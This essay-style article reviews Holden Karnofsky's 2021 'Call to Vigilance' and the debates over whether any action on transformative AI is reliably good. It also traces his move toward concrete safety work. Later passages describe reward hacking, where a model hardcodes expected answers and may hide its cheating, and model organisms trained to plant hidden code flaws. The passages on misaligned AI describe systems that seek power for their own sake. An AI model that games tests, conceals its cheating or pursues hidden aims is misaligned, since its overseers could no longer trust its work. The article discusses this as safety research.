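# Karnofsky's "Call to Vigilance": preparing to act on transformative AI when it is unclear what helps

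## What the 2021 essay said and what it asked readers to do

*Call to Vigilance* is a short essay by Holden Karnofsky about how to respond to the possibility that artificial intelligence will transform the world within a few decades. Karnofsky posted it to the Effective Altruism Forum on 15 September 2021 as the last piece in the series "The Most Important Century". He asked readers to take the few actions that look good on almost any view of the problem and otherwise to prepare to act later, whereas essays that try to draw attention to a neglected problem usually end by asking for something specific. Whether this was good advice depends on whether anyone can tell which actions help, whether that becomes clearer early enough to be useful, and whether people who prepare eventually act.

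Before writing the series, Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which looks for global health and development charities with strong evidence behind them, and then Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker that takes more risks. The series appeared on his blog, Cold Takes. He told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that he wrote it because Open Philanthropy was basing very large decisions about money and people on a belief about AI that nobody had set out in one place, so sceptics had nothing to read and criticise.

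### The argument of the series

That belief is the "most important century" hypothesis, which holds that AI developed this century could set the course of civilisation for a very long time. In the collected edition, *The Most Important Century* (2021), Karnofsky divides it into two claims. The first is that humans as we know them may stop being the main force in world events. The second is that whatever takes over may build stable civilisations that fill the galaxy for billions of years. He thinks it very unclear whether this would be good or bad, but argues that many outcomes are possible and that people alive now have some chance to affect which one occurs.

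The hypothesis depends on transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Karnofsky focuses on one kind, which he calls PASTA ("process for automating scientific and technological advancement"). PASTA could be one system or many, as long as together they can do everything people now do to advance science and technology, and it need not match humans at anything else.

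Karnofsky argues that PASTA would matter so much because of a feedback loop, which he summarises in *The "most important century" blog post series*. For most of economic history, more resources led to more people, who had more ideas, which produced more resources. A couple of hundred years ago, population growth levelled off, and extra resources began to make people richer without making many more of them. AI systems that do research would restore the loop, because extra resources could buy more AI systems, which would have more ideas, including ideas for building AI more cheaply. Standard growth models imply that fully automating innovation would send productivity to infinity this century. Karnofsky takes this as a sign that changes most people would expect to be thousands of years away could follow soon after PASTA.

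His main example of such a change is digital people, who would be fully conscious but exist as software, live in virtual environments, and be able to copy themselves or run at different speeds. They might live without disease or poverty. But a ruler who controlled their environments might hold absolute power over them indefinitely.

The worst possibility the series considers is misaligned AI, which has aims that conflict with what humans want. Karnofsky uses AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, to explain how this could arise. Nobody programmed it with rules of strategy. After each game, training strengthened or weakened connections in a network of artificial neurons. The resulting program plays superbly, but its designers can mostly only guess at how it chooses a move. If developers trained PASTA in a similar way, they would select for results and could easily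 miss what the system had come to aim at. Karnofsky imagines a system that is rewarded whenever it gains control of more electric power, because advancing technology often has that effect, and so comes to seek electric power for its own sake. Its designers might not notice this until the system was quite powerful. The alignment problem is the problem of building AI systems that do not pursue aims their makers and users would reject.

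In a footnote, Karnofsky puts the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He bases these numbers mainly on a method called "biological anchors", which compares the computation needed to train an AI with estimates for the human brain and for evolution, then projects when such training would become affordable. He concedes that no expert consensus supports his claims, though none contradicts them either, because no field of experts on the question existed.

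The forecast puts most of the probability after 2036, so a reader who spent five years after 2021 learning about AI or changing career could expect to be ready in time. It also leaves roughly a one in three chance that transformative AI does not arrive this century.

### From a call to action to a call to vigilance

*Call to Vigilance* opens with a recap, which the Forum copy reproduces in full. Karnofsky thinks it highly probable that the coming decades will bring PASTA, then a productivity explosion that yields further transformative technologies, and with them the seed of a stable galaxy-wide civilisation. He holds back from giving instructions because it is unclear whether many of the obvious actions would help or harm. He had argued this in the previous post, where he described how people who mainly want AI built carefully and people who mainly care who builds it first often favour contradictory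 actions.

This kind of doubt is more awkward than the kind charities usually face. Donors who don't know whether a gift will save ten lives or a hundred still have good reason to give, but if they suspect it might lead to deaths, they have reason to stop and find out. Giving more would increase the possible harm along with the possible good.

Karnofsky writes that he feels "an odd mix of intensity, urgency, confusion and hesitance", and that neither excitement nor fearful avoidance fits. In a small, joking table, he says the right reaction to hearing that something could be a billion-dollar company is to cheer and go for it, while the right reaction to hearing that this could be the most important century is to feel slightly sick and sit down to think. Enthusiasm helps the founders of a promising company because they have at least a rough idea of what to do next. Karnofsky, by contrast,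 feels "underqualified and ignorant" about the next step, and he admits that such a mood is hard to spread.

Karnofsky's central advice to readers who find the series convincing is to take whatever robustly good actions they can now, and otherwise to put themselves in a better position to take important actions "when the time comes", rather than rushing to do something and then moving on. He suggests four things this advice could mean.

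Karnofsky first asks readers to find ways to learn about and interact with AI, science and technology generally, and the relevant parts of policy and national security. Interacting with these fields takes more than reading about them. He includes science and technology because so much of the hypothesis depends on an explosion in both. He doesn't explain why he includes policy and security, but the previous post suggests a reason, since much of it concerns what governments might do with a sudden technological lead.

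Karnofsky also advises readers to take opportunities to move into work that is more likely to be relevant to transformative AI, and refers them to 80,000 Hours for help. That way, when a useful action does become clear, more people will already have the skills or job it requires.

He also urges readers to meet others who share the concern, because he believes from his own experience that such connections have been among the biggest drivers of people coming to do high-impact work. The best venue he knows is the effective altruism community, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, and he directs readers to the Centre for Effective Altruism to find it. His experience is thin evidence, since a grantmaker inside that community is most likely to meet people who came to the work through it.

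Last, Karnofsky asked readers to take any opportunity they saw for a robustly helpful action, meaning one that looks helpful under most plausible views of how AI will go. His previous post had listed a few, including technical alignment research. A reader able to do such work had no reason to wait, so the essay was not purely about the future.

### The form

Karnofsky did ask readers to do one thing immediately, which was to fill in a short form with their skills and interests. At work, he or a colleague often looked for a particular kind of person, perhaps to fill a post at an organisation that Open Philanthropy funded or to lend expertise on some topic. He expected such openings to multiply, and he thought a major difficulty would be knowing who the candidates were and what they could do. He promised that nobody would sell the information and that people could opt out of messages at any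 time. He granted that filling in a form might be less satisfying than signing a petition or making a donation.

The form applies the essay's idea on a small scale. It takes a few minutes to fill in, doesn't commit anyone to a view about which AI strategy is right, and helps only if someone later knows what to ask for and looks for people to do it. That last condition is also its weakness. On 25 June 2024 Karnofsky added a note sending readers to a census that 80,000 Hours was compiling of people interested in catastrophic risks from AI, whose organisers would contact respondents if suitable jobs came up. He described the census as more up to date than his own form and more likely to see active use. He seems to concede that the form was no longer much use, and he gives no figure for how many people it had ever matched with work. The census tied registration more closely to hiring, because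 80,000 Hours offered to share the answers with more than 100 potential employers and co-founders.

### The runway

The essay closes with an image from an earlier post in the series, which compares the world to people on a plane speeding down a runway who don't know why they are moving so fast or what comes next. Karnofsky gives a fuller version in his summary of the series, where the passengers discuss how to wear a seatbelt comfortably, enjoy the white lines rushing by with their families, or argue over whose fault the background roar is. He complains that most commentary on current events similarly takes the acceleration for granted.

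Karnofsky writes that he would love to say he has worked out what is happening and what future to plan for, but he has not. He offers a dim outline of very large events, argues that they are nearer than they seem, and senses that the familiar rules may not hold. He is confident that civilisation is not yet up to the challenge, and he thinks changing that has to start with more people taking the situation seriously.

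The image of a plane taking off fits the essay's mood better than its advice. Passengers can't affect take-off, but the reason to prepare is that some readers might one day be able to influence what happens with transformative AI.

### Misreadings

The 2021 essay asked readers to do much more than wait, though Karnofsky himself has since encouraged the impression that waiting was all it advised. In a 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he called the question of what to do "the lamest part" of the series. He summed up his message at the time as "I don't have any actions for you", and said readers could follow the news and wait for something to do. But the essay's requests included changing career, which is a far bigger undertaking than signing a petition, and taking robustly good actions, which readers could begin immediately. The essay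 is the better guide to what he advised, because in 2025 he was speaking off the cuff and contrasting the earlier period with a present in which he saw plenty of concrete work. His later summary is fair in one respect, since apart from the form, the essay gave the ordinary reader nothing definite to do and finish.

Karnofsky's warning against rushing doesn't rule out acting. He objects to a quick gesture followed by a return to normal life. A hasty donation could both do harm and leave the donor feeling that they had dealt with the matter.

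The essay takes about five minutes to read and mostly describes an attitude. Karnofsky does not compare the value of acting now with the value of acting later, though some readers may think he does, and his claim that many actions could backfire comes from the previous post. He does not say how readers would recognise that "the time" has come, or after what date continued preparation should count as a failure. Someone who followed AI closely for ten years, made friends in the field and never did anything else could therefore claim to have taken the advice.

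### Early responses

None of the comments under the Forum copy discussed that gap or disputed the advice. One reader asked for the second-best place to find community, after effective altruism. Karnofsky had no particular answer, but he mentioned people worried about advanced AI who do not call themselves effective altruists, such as those connected to or inspired by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Another reader asked why he kept writing about a galaxy-wide civilisation and not a larger one. He replied that he chose the galaxy mostly because its size made certain figures easy to estimate, and that he would expect to run into another spacefaring civilisation at some point beyond it.

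The comment most relevant to the advice came about three and a half years later, when a reader asked how the forecast had changed. The reader wrote that, given the progress in AI since 2022, a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 now seemed "incredibly low". If the reader is right, people who took up the call in 2021 had much less time to prepare than Karnofsky's forecast implied.

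## The case for preparing first, and the doubt that any action is reliably good

Karnofsky's advice to prepare depends on his claim that many obvious actions could backfire. He defends that claim in the companion essay, *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021).

### Caution and competition

Karnofsky describes two frames for the problem. People who take the caution frame care most about how the world develops something like PASTA, and fear that developers will rush. People who take the competition frame care most about who develops it first, because the leading government or company could make many of the decisions about the technologies that follow.

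The caution frame draws on Karnofsky's ranking of possible outcomes. He ranks misaligned AI last and what he calls adversarial technological maturity slightly above it. In that second outcome, rival countries or coalitions already have advanced AI and digital people, and race to copy themselves and expand through space. They might go to war, or one person might end up in permanent control of much of the galaxy. It would be better if governments negotiated limits beforehand, for instance on how many digital people each country could create. The best outcome would be enough coordination to delay every irreversible step while people worked out what future they wanted, a period the philosopher Toby Ord calls the Long Reflection. Karnofsky allows for exceptions, since a race won by people who deliberately inflict suffering could be worse than misaligned AI.

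The two frames often lead to opposite actions. Suppose one AI company has unusually thoughtful leaders. Someone in the competition frame might try to speed it up so that it beats a less scrupulous rival. Someone in the caution frame would object that this leaves less time for alignment research and pushes the rival to hurry too. The cautious person would rather discourage governments and investors from pouring money into AI, which the other would see as giving up the lead. On foreign policy, people in the competition frame tend to favour confrontation with rival powers, while those in the caution frame tend to favour cooperation. Karnofsky admits that he is simplifying, because a cautious person might want one country to hurry now and use its lead to slow down later.

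Karnofsky feared that people would overrate competition by default. Helping the good guys beat the bad guys is more exciting than helping everyone avoid a disaster caused by sloppy design, and people tend to be overconfident about who the good guys are. Speeding up a favoured company can also be lucrative. Misaligned AI sounds like science fiction, and it is easier to be scared of a rival country. These are reasons to distrust the popularity of the competition frame, but they don't show that the frame is wrong. Karnofsky says he puts serious weight on both competition and caution.

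### How hard is the alignment problem?

The choice between the frames depends heavily on how hard the alignment problem is. If solving it takes decades of unhurried work, speeding up even the best company is reckless. If it is easy, whoever builds advanced AI first can probably use it as they wish, so it matters much more who that is.

Karnofsky shows how little agreement there was by citing an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Respondents estimated how likely the future was to turn out drastically worse than it could have been, either because humanity did too little technical safety research or because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. Their answers ranged from below 5% to above 95%, with almost everything in between. Only 44 people replied, and all of them had been chosen for their work on the subject, so the survey is weak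 evidence of how large the risk is. It is better evidence of disagreement, because even people with similar jobs and concerns gave such different answers. In a more detailed private survey, estimates of the chance of doom before 2070 ranged from below 1% to above 50%.

Some experts still disagree sharply about the risk from AI, despite more years of research. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Two well-known people at the extremes can't show how opinion in the field has moved, but their disagreement shows that progress in AI need not settle the question.

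Karnofsky lists other open questions, such as whether transformative AI is 10 to 20 years away or much further, whether AI will go from limited to very capable suddenly or gradually, and whether governments or private companies should lead. He also asks what anyone should hope a government would do if it gained the power to speed up science dramatically, which would remain unanswered even if the alignment problem were solved.

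### What still looked helpful in 2021

Karnofsky nonetheless thought a few things were clearly worth doing. One was technical alignment research, including training AI systems on human feedback, working out how they reason, and preventing their worst mistakes. Another was research into the open questions. He also favoured helping governments and societies become "nicer", meaning more inclusive and more likely to put thoughtful people in charge, because that seemed good whichever country led on AI. Finally, he wanted to spread ideas and build communities so that more people in governments and AI companies would understand the stakes.

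This list is less neutral between the frames than he suggests. He wanted more people who took the caution frame seriously, and someone who thinks alignment is easy and fears an authoritarian lead might not want them inside the leading American companies. Training on human feedback can also make AI products more useful and so attract more investment, which someone worried about haste might regret. Research into the open questions has the best claim to be robustly good, since people in both frames would benefit from the answers.

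Karnofsky added that people could donate, but that even $1 trillion sent to the right place would not let everyone relax about the alignment problem, because too few people had done the thinking needed to spend it well. In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said the case for donating was getting stronger, partly because there was more to fund and partly because it was awkward for a few very large funders to cover everything.

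### The argument in steps

Karnofsky never sets out his argument formally. The following reconstruction combines the companion essay with *Call to Vigilance*:

1. People alive now may be able to affect how the arrival of transformative AI goes, and a great deal depends on it.
2. Many of the obvious actions look helpful in one frame and harmful in the other.
3. Nobody can say with confidence which frame deserves more weight, because that depends on unanswered questions.
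4. For many actions, therefore, nobody knows whether the overall effect would be good or bad.
5. Some of the questions will become clearer while there is still time to act on the answers.
6. People who already have relevant knowledge, jobs and contacts will be able to do more when that happens.
7. A few actions look good in either frame.
8. So people should take those few actions now and otherwise prepare.

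Step 5 is the weakest. Karnofsky only hopes that alignment research will grow and clarify how hard the problem is, and he gives no reason to think it will do so in time. Step 7 is also open to doubt, and some philosophers would reject it altogether.

### When waiting pays

An example, which is not Karnofsky's own, shows how much the fifth step matters. Suppose an action has a 51% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 49% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value, the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is 51 − 49 = 2.

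Now suppose that waiting provides a signal about whether the action is good, and the signal is right 80% of the time. Someone who waits and acts only on a favourable signal gains 100 when the action is good and the signal is right, which adds 0.51 × 0.8 × 100 = 40.8 to the expected value. They lose 100 when the action is bad and the signal is wrong, which subtracts 0.49 × 0.2 × 100 = 9.8. The expected value of waiting is therefore 31, before subtracting any loss from delay. The table also includes a case with a weaker signal and a case where the action already looks good.

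| Chance that the action is good | Chance that the signal is right | Value of acting now | Value of waiting, before the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 80% | 2 | 31 |
| 51% | 55% | 2 | 6 |
| 80% | 80% | 60 | 60 |

If *p* is the chance that the action is good and *q* is the chance that the signal is right, acting now is worth 100(2*p* − 1), while waiting and following the signal is worth 100(*p* + *q* − 1). Waiting is better only when *q* is larger than *p*, meaning the future signal is more reliable than present judgement. In the last row *p* and *q* are equal, so any loss from delay favours acting now. This fits Karnofsky's advice to take robustly good actions immediately and hold back from doubtful ones.

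The example assumes that the opportunity to act will still exist after waiting. With the 80% signal, waiting still beats acting now if the opportunity has at least about a 7% chance of remaining. With the 55% signal, that chance has to be above one in three. The example also assumes that the signal arrives in time and that the person who waited then acts on it. Finally, it treats learning as a result of waiting, but some actions also produce information. Karnofsky, for example, valued alignment research partly because it could show how big a threat misaligned AI is.

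### Ord on the timing of work

Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), gave a different argument for preparing first. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential. Ord points out that people are "nearsighted" about such risks, because the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. Someone who spends a decade on AI safety might learn that another risk mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. So, other things being equal, an hour of work on a particular threat is worth more later.

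But Ord thinks some kinds of work are more valuable when done early. If a group is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it sooner saves more effort. Education and political influence last, so someone who gains them early has longer to use them. Ord also thinks an hour spent building a movement early could plausibly produce a hundred hours of later work, although growing too fast can change a movement's values or make it collapse. He concludes that people should start by setting direction and building capacity, and leave most direct work on specific risks until later. He guesses that research on specific risks could be less than a tenth as valuable if done early rather than later, while work on growth or direction could be ten times as valuable.

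Ord's argument supports much of Karnofsky's advice to learn, change career and meet people. But Ord is mainly concerned that a researcher who picks the wrong problem will waste a decade, while Karnofsky worries that the work might leave the world worse off. Ord also makes exceptions for direct research that shows whether a risk is credible or attracts other researchers, and for research that has to go through a long series of stages.

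Ord's division of labour depends on how much time is left. In 2014 he relied on surveys in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among leading researchers, which left 25 to 35 years. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), his own median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. He warns that nobody can wait for this uncertainty to clear up, because it probably won't until events are already happening and only the bluntest responses are left. He is writing about timing, but the same could easily be true of uncertainty about which actions help. Ord still recommends slow projects, such as completing a PhD or founding a research field, because they are so valuable if AI takes longer. He also recommends work that hedges against AI coming soon.

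### Robustly good actions may not exist

Karnofsky's argument requires that some actions have benefits clear enough to rely on. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves gives a reason to doubt that any do, at least for someone who counts all the consequences of what they do. She starts with a case that she thinks raises no problem. Helping an old lady across the road could, through a long chain of accidents, lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century. But refusing to help her could do so just as easily, so the two possibilities cancel out in an estimate of expected value.

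Complex cluelessness, as Greaves calls it, is harder to dismiss. It arises when someone has reasons to think that the unforeseeable effects of one action would tend to be much better than those of another, different reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is distributing malaria bednets. Charity evaluators count the young children whose lives the nets save, but saving children also changes the size of the population, which may have larger effects than the ones the evaluators count. The arguments that the world has too many people and the arguments that it has too few are not symmetrical, so nobody can assume that they cancel out. The dispute between caution and competition likewise has different reasons on each side and no clear way to weigh them.

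Greaves explores the idea that a rational person in this position should hold a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Someone might think the chance that an action is good lies anywhere from 45% to 55%. In the example above, acting now would then be worth anything from −10 to +10. A lenient rule permits any action that no alternative beats across the whole range, so the person may choose arbitrarily. A strict rule forbids an action if some alternative beats it anywhere in the range, which may leave nothing permissible. Greaves thinks the most promising account is that there is no fact about whether such an action is permissible, which would explain why these decisions feel so uncomfortable.

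She isn't sure the problem is deep, because choosing a degree or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and most people manage without being paralysed. She also concedes that a sceptic may be right that people should simply settle on a probability and act on it. Karnofsky's argument still holds for someone who does this, though it rests on a personal judgement that others may reasonably not share.

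Anthony DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, goes further. He uses "unawareness" to mean that people cannot conceive of many of the futures their actions might bring about, so they can't weigh them up. DiGiovanni (2026), in a post also called *Cluelessness*, restates the argument for people who want to do the most good for everyone, however distant in space or time. He says they need a reason to prefer one action on those grounds, namely a reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would prefer it too. He thinks they understand the consequences too coarsely to have such a reason. They have no experience of superintelligence or of civilisations spreading through space, and effective altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that made an apparently good action look bad.

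A common reply is that the unknown effects should cancel out on average. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing whether they are good or bad overall is different from knowing that they cancel out. Another reply is that people also use rough models to make everyday decisions without being clueless. He answers that people understand everyday situations much better and have a record of success to rely on. This is his best point, because nobody has a record of improving outcomes over a billion years.

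DiGiovanni's objection also applies to preparation, since he thinks that leaving the decision to better-informed people in the future fails for similar reasons. For example, a person who joins an AI company to gain influence for later may mostly help the company move faster. In terms of the earlier formula, if people can't say whether the signal about an action's total effects will be right more than half the time, they also can't say that waiting for it is better. When a commenter asked whether humans would always be clueless, DiGiovanni replied that much more evidence and better models could plausibly help with some comparisons, but that getting them seemed really hard.

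He thinks honesty and compassion can still guide people who have no idea what the total consequences of their actions will be. His argument has much less force against someone who only wants to lower the chance of an AI disaster in the next 20 years. Karnofsky can't easily use that reply, though, because much of the urgency in his series comes from what could happen across the galaxy.

### Karnofsky's own doubts in 2025

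Karnofsky has come to partly agree with this objection. In the 2025 interview, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked him whether someone could now be about 60% confident that an AI safety project would help, or only closer to 51%. Karnofsky said that anyone confident of improving the next several billion years is wrong. He put the odds at "50+ε%", meaning barely above even, and expected them to look closer to even as people learned more.

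Karnofsky illustrated this doubt with alignment research, even though he had listed it among clearly valuable actions in 2021. A promising technique might draw people away from another approach that would have worked. It might also succeed but make everyone think the problem was more solved than it was. He agreed with Wiblin that a group of people might use better control over AI to seize power, and added that humans who took over the world might be more likely than AI systems to inflict suffering deliberately. Alignment might even keep unsophisticated humans in charge of the universe forever when wiser successors would have done better. Some of these possibilities are remote, but false reassurance is an ordinary danger that anyone planning alignment research should take seriously.

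Karnofsky also doubted that giving governments more options is neutral. A company unsure what to do can sensibly keep its options open because it will make the later choice itself, but someone who gives a government a new power over AI doesn't know who will be in office when it is used, or what they will want. The same doubt applies to preparing public institutions to act later, which might otherwise seem an obvious way to follow his 2021 advice.

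He accepted that odds of 60 to 40 were more reasonable for smaller aims, but said that people who want a modest but reliably positive impact should perhaps work on farm animal welfare or global poverty. He still thought AI was probably the most important thing to work on, but because he was unsure whether the work helps or harms, he doubted that it was several orders of magnitude better than other causes.

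Wiblin objected that doubling all the work on AI safety and governance surely had a better than 51% chance of helping. Karnofsky agreed, because noise averages out over many projects, but he noted that even trying to double everything could go wrong. To illustrate, suppose there are 1,000 projects, each with a 51% chance of doing one unit of good and a 49% chance of doing one unit of harm. If they succeed or fail independently, the total is positive about 73% of the time. With 10,000 projects, the figure rises to about 98%.

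Projects that share a mistake give much less protection. If human control of AI turned out to be bad, for example, a great deal of alignment research would be harmful. If all 1,000 projects were either good together or harmful together, the chance of a positive total would still be 51%. This is a reason to support people who disagree about AI strategy, since they are less likely to be wrong in the same way. But adding projects helps only if each one is more likely than not to do good, and DiGiovanni denies that anyone is in a position to say so.

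## How Karnofsky's advice moved from preparation to concrete work

Karnofsky's advice became more specific between 2022 and 2025, despite his doubts about the long-run effects of any project. He first listed questions for researchers, then listed kinds of jobs, and later named particular projects and urged people to apply for work on them.

### Research questions, jobs and institutions

Karnofsky started in 2022 with a list of research questions. An appendix, *Detailed discussion of important, actionable questions for the most important century*, explains how each answer would be useful, how someone might approach the question, and who was already working on it. The questions include how difficult alignment is likely to be, which experimental results would help answer that, and what alignment result would deserve a $1 billion prize. He had hesitated in 2021 partly because nobody could answer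 questions like these. But he thought such work suited people who needed very little guidance, which ruled out most readers.

In early 2023 Karnofsky wrote for a wider group. On 25 January he advised people with an audience, even a small one, on which messages about AI to spread. *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, published on 10 February, starts from the idea that people are generally far better at their jobs than at anything else. He recommended alignment research and engineering, information security, advising governments, political campaigns, forecasting, and helping other people into useful careers. He thought one more good person in security might plausibly help as much as one more in alignment. Security was also easier to enter, because it was already a large profession where newcomers could find mentors.

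Karnofsky gave readers who weren't ready to change jobs more definite advice on preparation than he had in 2021. He suggested building up the savings and flexibility to switch careers later. He saw few obvious places to donate, so he suggested setting money aside, perhaps in investments likely to grow if AI became much more capable.

Ten days later, in *What AI companies can do today to help*, he asked companies to prioritise alignment research, strong security and safety standards, and to avoid hype and acceleration. He also wrote on Cold Takes that they should prepare their staff and investors for decisions that would sacrifice profit to avoid a catastrophe. He was more hesitant about governments, writing in *How major governments can help with the most important century* on 24 February that they could be crucial in the long run but should probably proceed with caution.

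### The four-part approach

In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky grouped most of this work under four headings: alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful and careful AI lab, and information security.

Karnofsky thought alignment methods that worked only for roughly human-level AI could be enough. If researchers could make those systems safe enough to use, large numbers of them could work on aligning their successors. He called this idea "very lazy" because it leaves the problem until everything is moving fast, but he thought it might succeed. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, he wrote that aligning human-level systems could plausibly be trivial or "fiendishly hard".

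Standards would begin with companies promising not to release a system unless they could show it was safe. Employees and investors might then press other companies to make the same promise, and governments could eventually write it into law and treaties. The purpose was partly to give companies a commercial reason to work on safety, since they would have to show a product was safe before they could sell it.

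A careful lab at the frontier could fund research on the most advanced models, influence regulation, and use its first very powerful systems to reduce risk. Karnofsky also warned that such a lab could do a lot of harm by leaving everyone else less time to prepare, and he stressed that he wasn't telling people to start one.

The lab's caution would do little good if someone stole its model. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that a thief with the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, could run and modify the system without paying to train it.

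The interview also helps explain why he no longer wanted to wait for clarity. He said he was very sympathetic to people who prefer to deal with problems as they arise, and that he might have worked on something else if AI's problems could be handled that way. But he thought the step from nearly human-level systems to ones that rapidly advance science might take only months or years. That weakens the 2021 case for preparing, which assumed that people would learn which actions help while they could still take them.

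His published timelines had changed less than his advice. In February 2023 he still gave more than a 10% chance of PASTA within about 15 years, close to his 2021 figure. That July he told Wiblin that such AI might be 30 years away or only a few years away.

### "This might be it"

In *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century* (18 January 2024), Karnofsky wrote that concrete opportunities had been hard to point to about two years earlier, but that this was changing. He told readers who had been waiting for the right moment to act that "this might be it", though he added "Or not!"

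He listed jobs at the UK AI Safety Institute, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, along with fellowships leading into US policy. Many involved evals, which are tests for dangerous capabilities. A tester might ask a model how to build a biological weapon and judge how useful the answer would be to an attacker. Under the standards he hoped for, a developer would have to add safeguards after a worrying result.

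Eleven months earlier, Karnofsky had listed developing safety standards among projects so new that nobody could expect much mentoring. Now established organisations were hiring software engineers to help with this work, including people who knew little about AI. Someone who had spent 2021 to 2023 becoming a good engineer would have been well prepared, even if they had never studied alignment.

The vacancies are also relevant to his 2021 claim that too few people were working on the problem. He looked mainly for organisations with a strong AI focus and at least ten openings on the 80,000 Hours job board. Having that many openings suggests employers still wanted more people than they had, though the number of vacancies doesn't measure how fast the field had grown. By 2025 he thought the kind of shortage had changed. Five years earlier, funders had most wanted people who could found an organisation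 and develop a vague idea alone, but now there were plenty of good organisations to join.

### The 39 projects

Karnofsky went much further in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025 and released that October. He named 39 projects he wanted people to take on, and said they were only the ones he happened to know about. He called them "well-scoped object-level work", meaning that a person has a defined task, a manager and a supporting organisation, and can tell whether the task succeeded. Around 2016, by contrast, alignment researchers mostly theorised, because no AI was capable enough to be interesting to study. He recalled that praising someone's work at Open Philanthropy amounted to giving an opinion, since there was so little to measure.

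One project deals with reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without doing what the user wanted. Someone might ask for an app and receive code that only appears to work because the expected answers are written into it. Developers could try to remove every opportunity to cheat from training, but they are likely to miss some. Researchers have tried telling the model during training that cheating is fine, then telling it the opposite once it is in use. This is meant to stop training from rewarding the model for disobeying its instructions. Karnofsky said this apparently works to some extent, and researchers can check by comparing how often the model cheats. A lower count might only mean that the model is hiding it better, but he thought the models of 2025 were unreliable enough for researchers to put some limit on that possibility.

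Another project is building "model organisms", AI models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. The name comes from medicine, where scientists give mice cancer to test treatments. Researchers might train a model to plant hidden weaknesses in the code it writes, then see whether a detection method finds them. Because they created the fault, they know what the method should find. Karnofsky recommended such work in February 2023, when he could point to only a couple of early examples. Success in these tests is limited evidence, because a model that accidentally learned to deceive might do it differently.

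In security, Karnofsky had become more interested in protecting AI models from sabotage than from theft. Protection against sabotage helps even if most companies never adopt it. Suppose ten companies have similar models. If only three can stop thieves, a hostile state can steal from one of the other seven, so the protection achieves little. But if an attacker has sabotaged seven companies' models, the world is much better off with three it can still rely on. Security teams can also test protection against sabotage by trying to break in.

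Other projects need different skills. Karnofsky wanted people to stockpile better masks for pandemics and track how many people say they are in love with an AI. He also wanted them to find ways for a model to end a conversation, since AI systems might have interests that matter.

Karnofsky said it was "insane" for concerned people not to have tried to find a job in the field, though he didn't guarantee they would get one. He advised them to look through organisations with openings, find one whose work and people they liked, and apply.

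| | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Knowledge of AI, science, policy or security that might be useful later | Almost any professional skill, including engineering, law and operations |
| Money | Even $1 trillion would not settle the alignment problem | Opportunities to donate are "probably better than ever" |
| Urgency | Prepare, and avoid rushing into something | Look for a job now |
| A newcomer's first step | Learn, meet people and fill in the form | Search job listings and apply |

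Karnofsky's view of how people should choose work changed much less. In *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, he favoured skills that would stay useful if someone switched causes. In 2023 he told readers to "jog, don't sprint", and thought it better to build skills outside AI jobs than to rush into one that was a mediocre fit. In 2025 he still told people to choose by fit when they couldn't tell which job would do more good, and said he was scared by the idea of people forcing themselves into jobs they hate.

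His standard for action did change. In 2021 he asked for robustly good actions, but in 2025 he recommended work that he gave barely better than even odds of helping in the long run. Quick feedback doesn't resolve that uncertainty, because an engineer can find out within weeks whether a model cheats less, but not whether this made a catastrophe less likely. The new advice makes sense for someone willing to accept those odds because the stakes are so high. Far fewer than 39 projects would meet the 2021 standard if it were taken literally.

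### Joining Anthropic

Karnofsky took such a job in January 2025 at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He advises the company on preparing for risks from advanced AI, and much of his work concerns its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties AI development to safeguards. He told 80,000 Hours that a company with leading models can reduce risk in ways that others can't.

The approach Karnofsky described in most detail is developing safety measures cheap enough for rival AI companies to copy. One example is Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters against attempts to trick a model into giving dangerous help, such as instructions for making weapons. He compared this approach to farm animal welfare campaigns that Open Philanthropy had funded. Campaigners quickly won pledges from food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, because the change cost little compared with bad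 publicity. He estimated that companies kept about half of these pledges, perhaps more. He accepted that cheap measures wouldn't make AI safe, and said he saw no way to get the risk really low without government policy.

He also hoped that a company with a reputation for responsibility would attract talented staff, which would push its rivals to compete on safety. A company with powerful, popular models can also study how those models behave and how people use them, then publish the evidence.

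Anthropic is a difficult test of these ideas because Karnofsky has so much at stake in it. His wife is its president and a co-founder. He disclosed in 2023 that she held shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the conflict of interest predates his job there. Wiblin put the family's stake in Anthropic at tens or possibly hundreds of millions of dollars. Karnofsky called the concern "totally legitimate". He said he had never cared much about money, but he didn't expect people to believe him and they shouldn't trust him in general. The conflict was also part of why he joined Anthropic, since a nonprofit's main advantage is its neutrality and nobody would have seen him as neutral at one.

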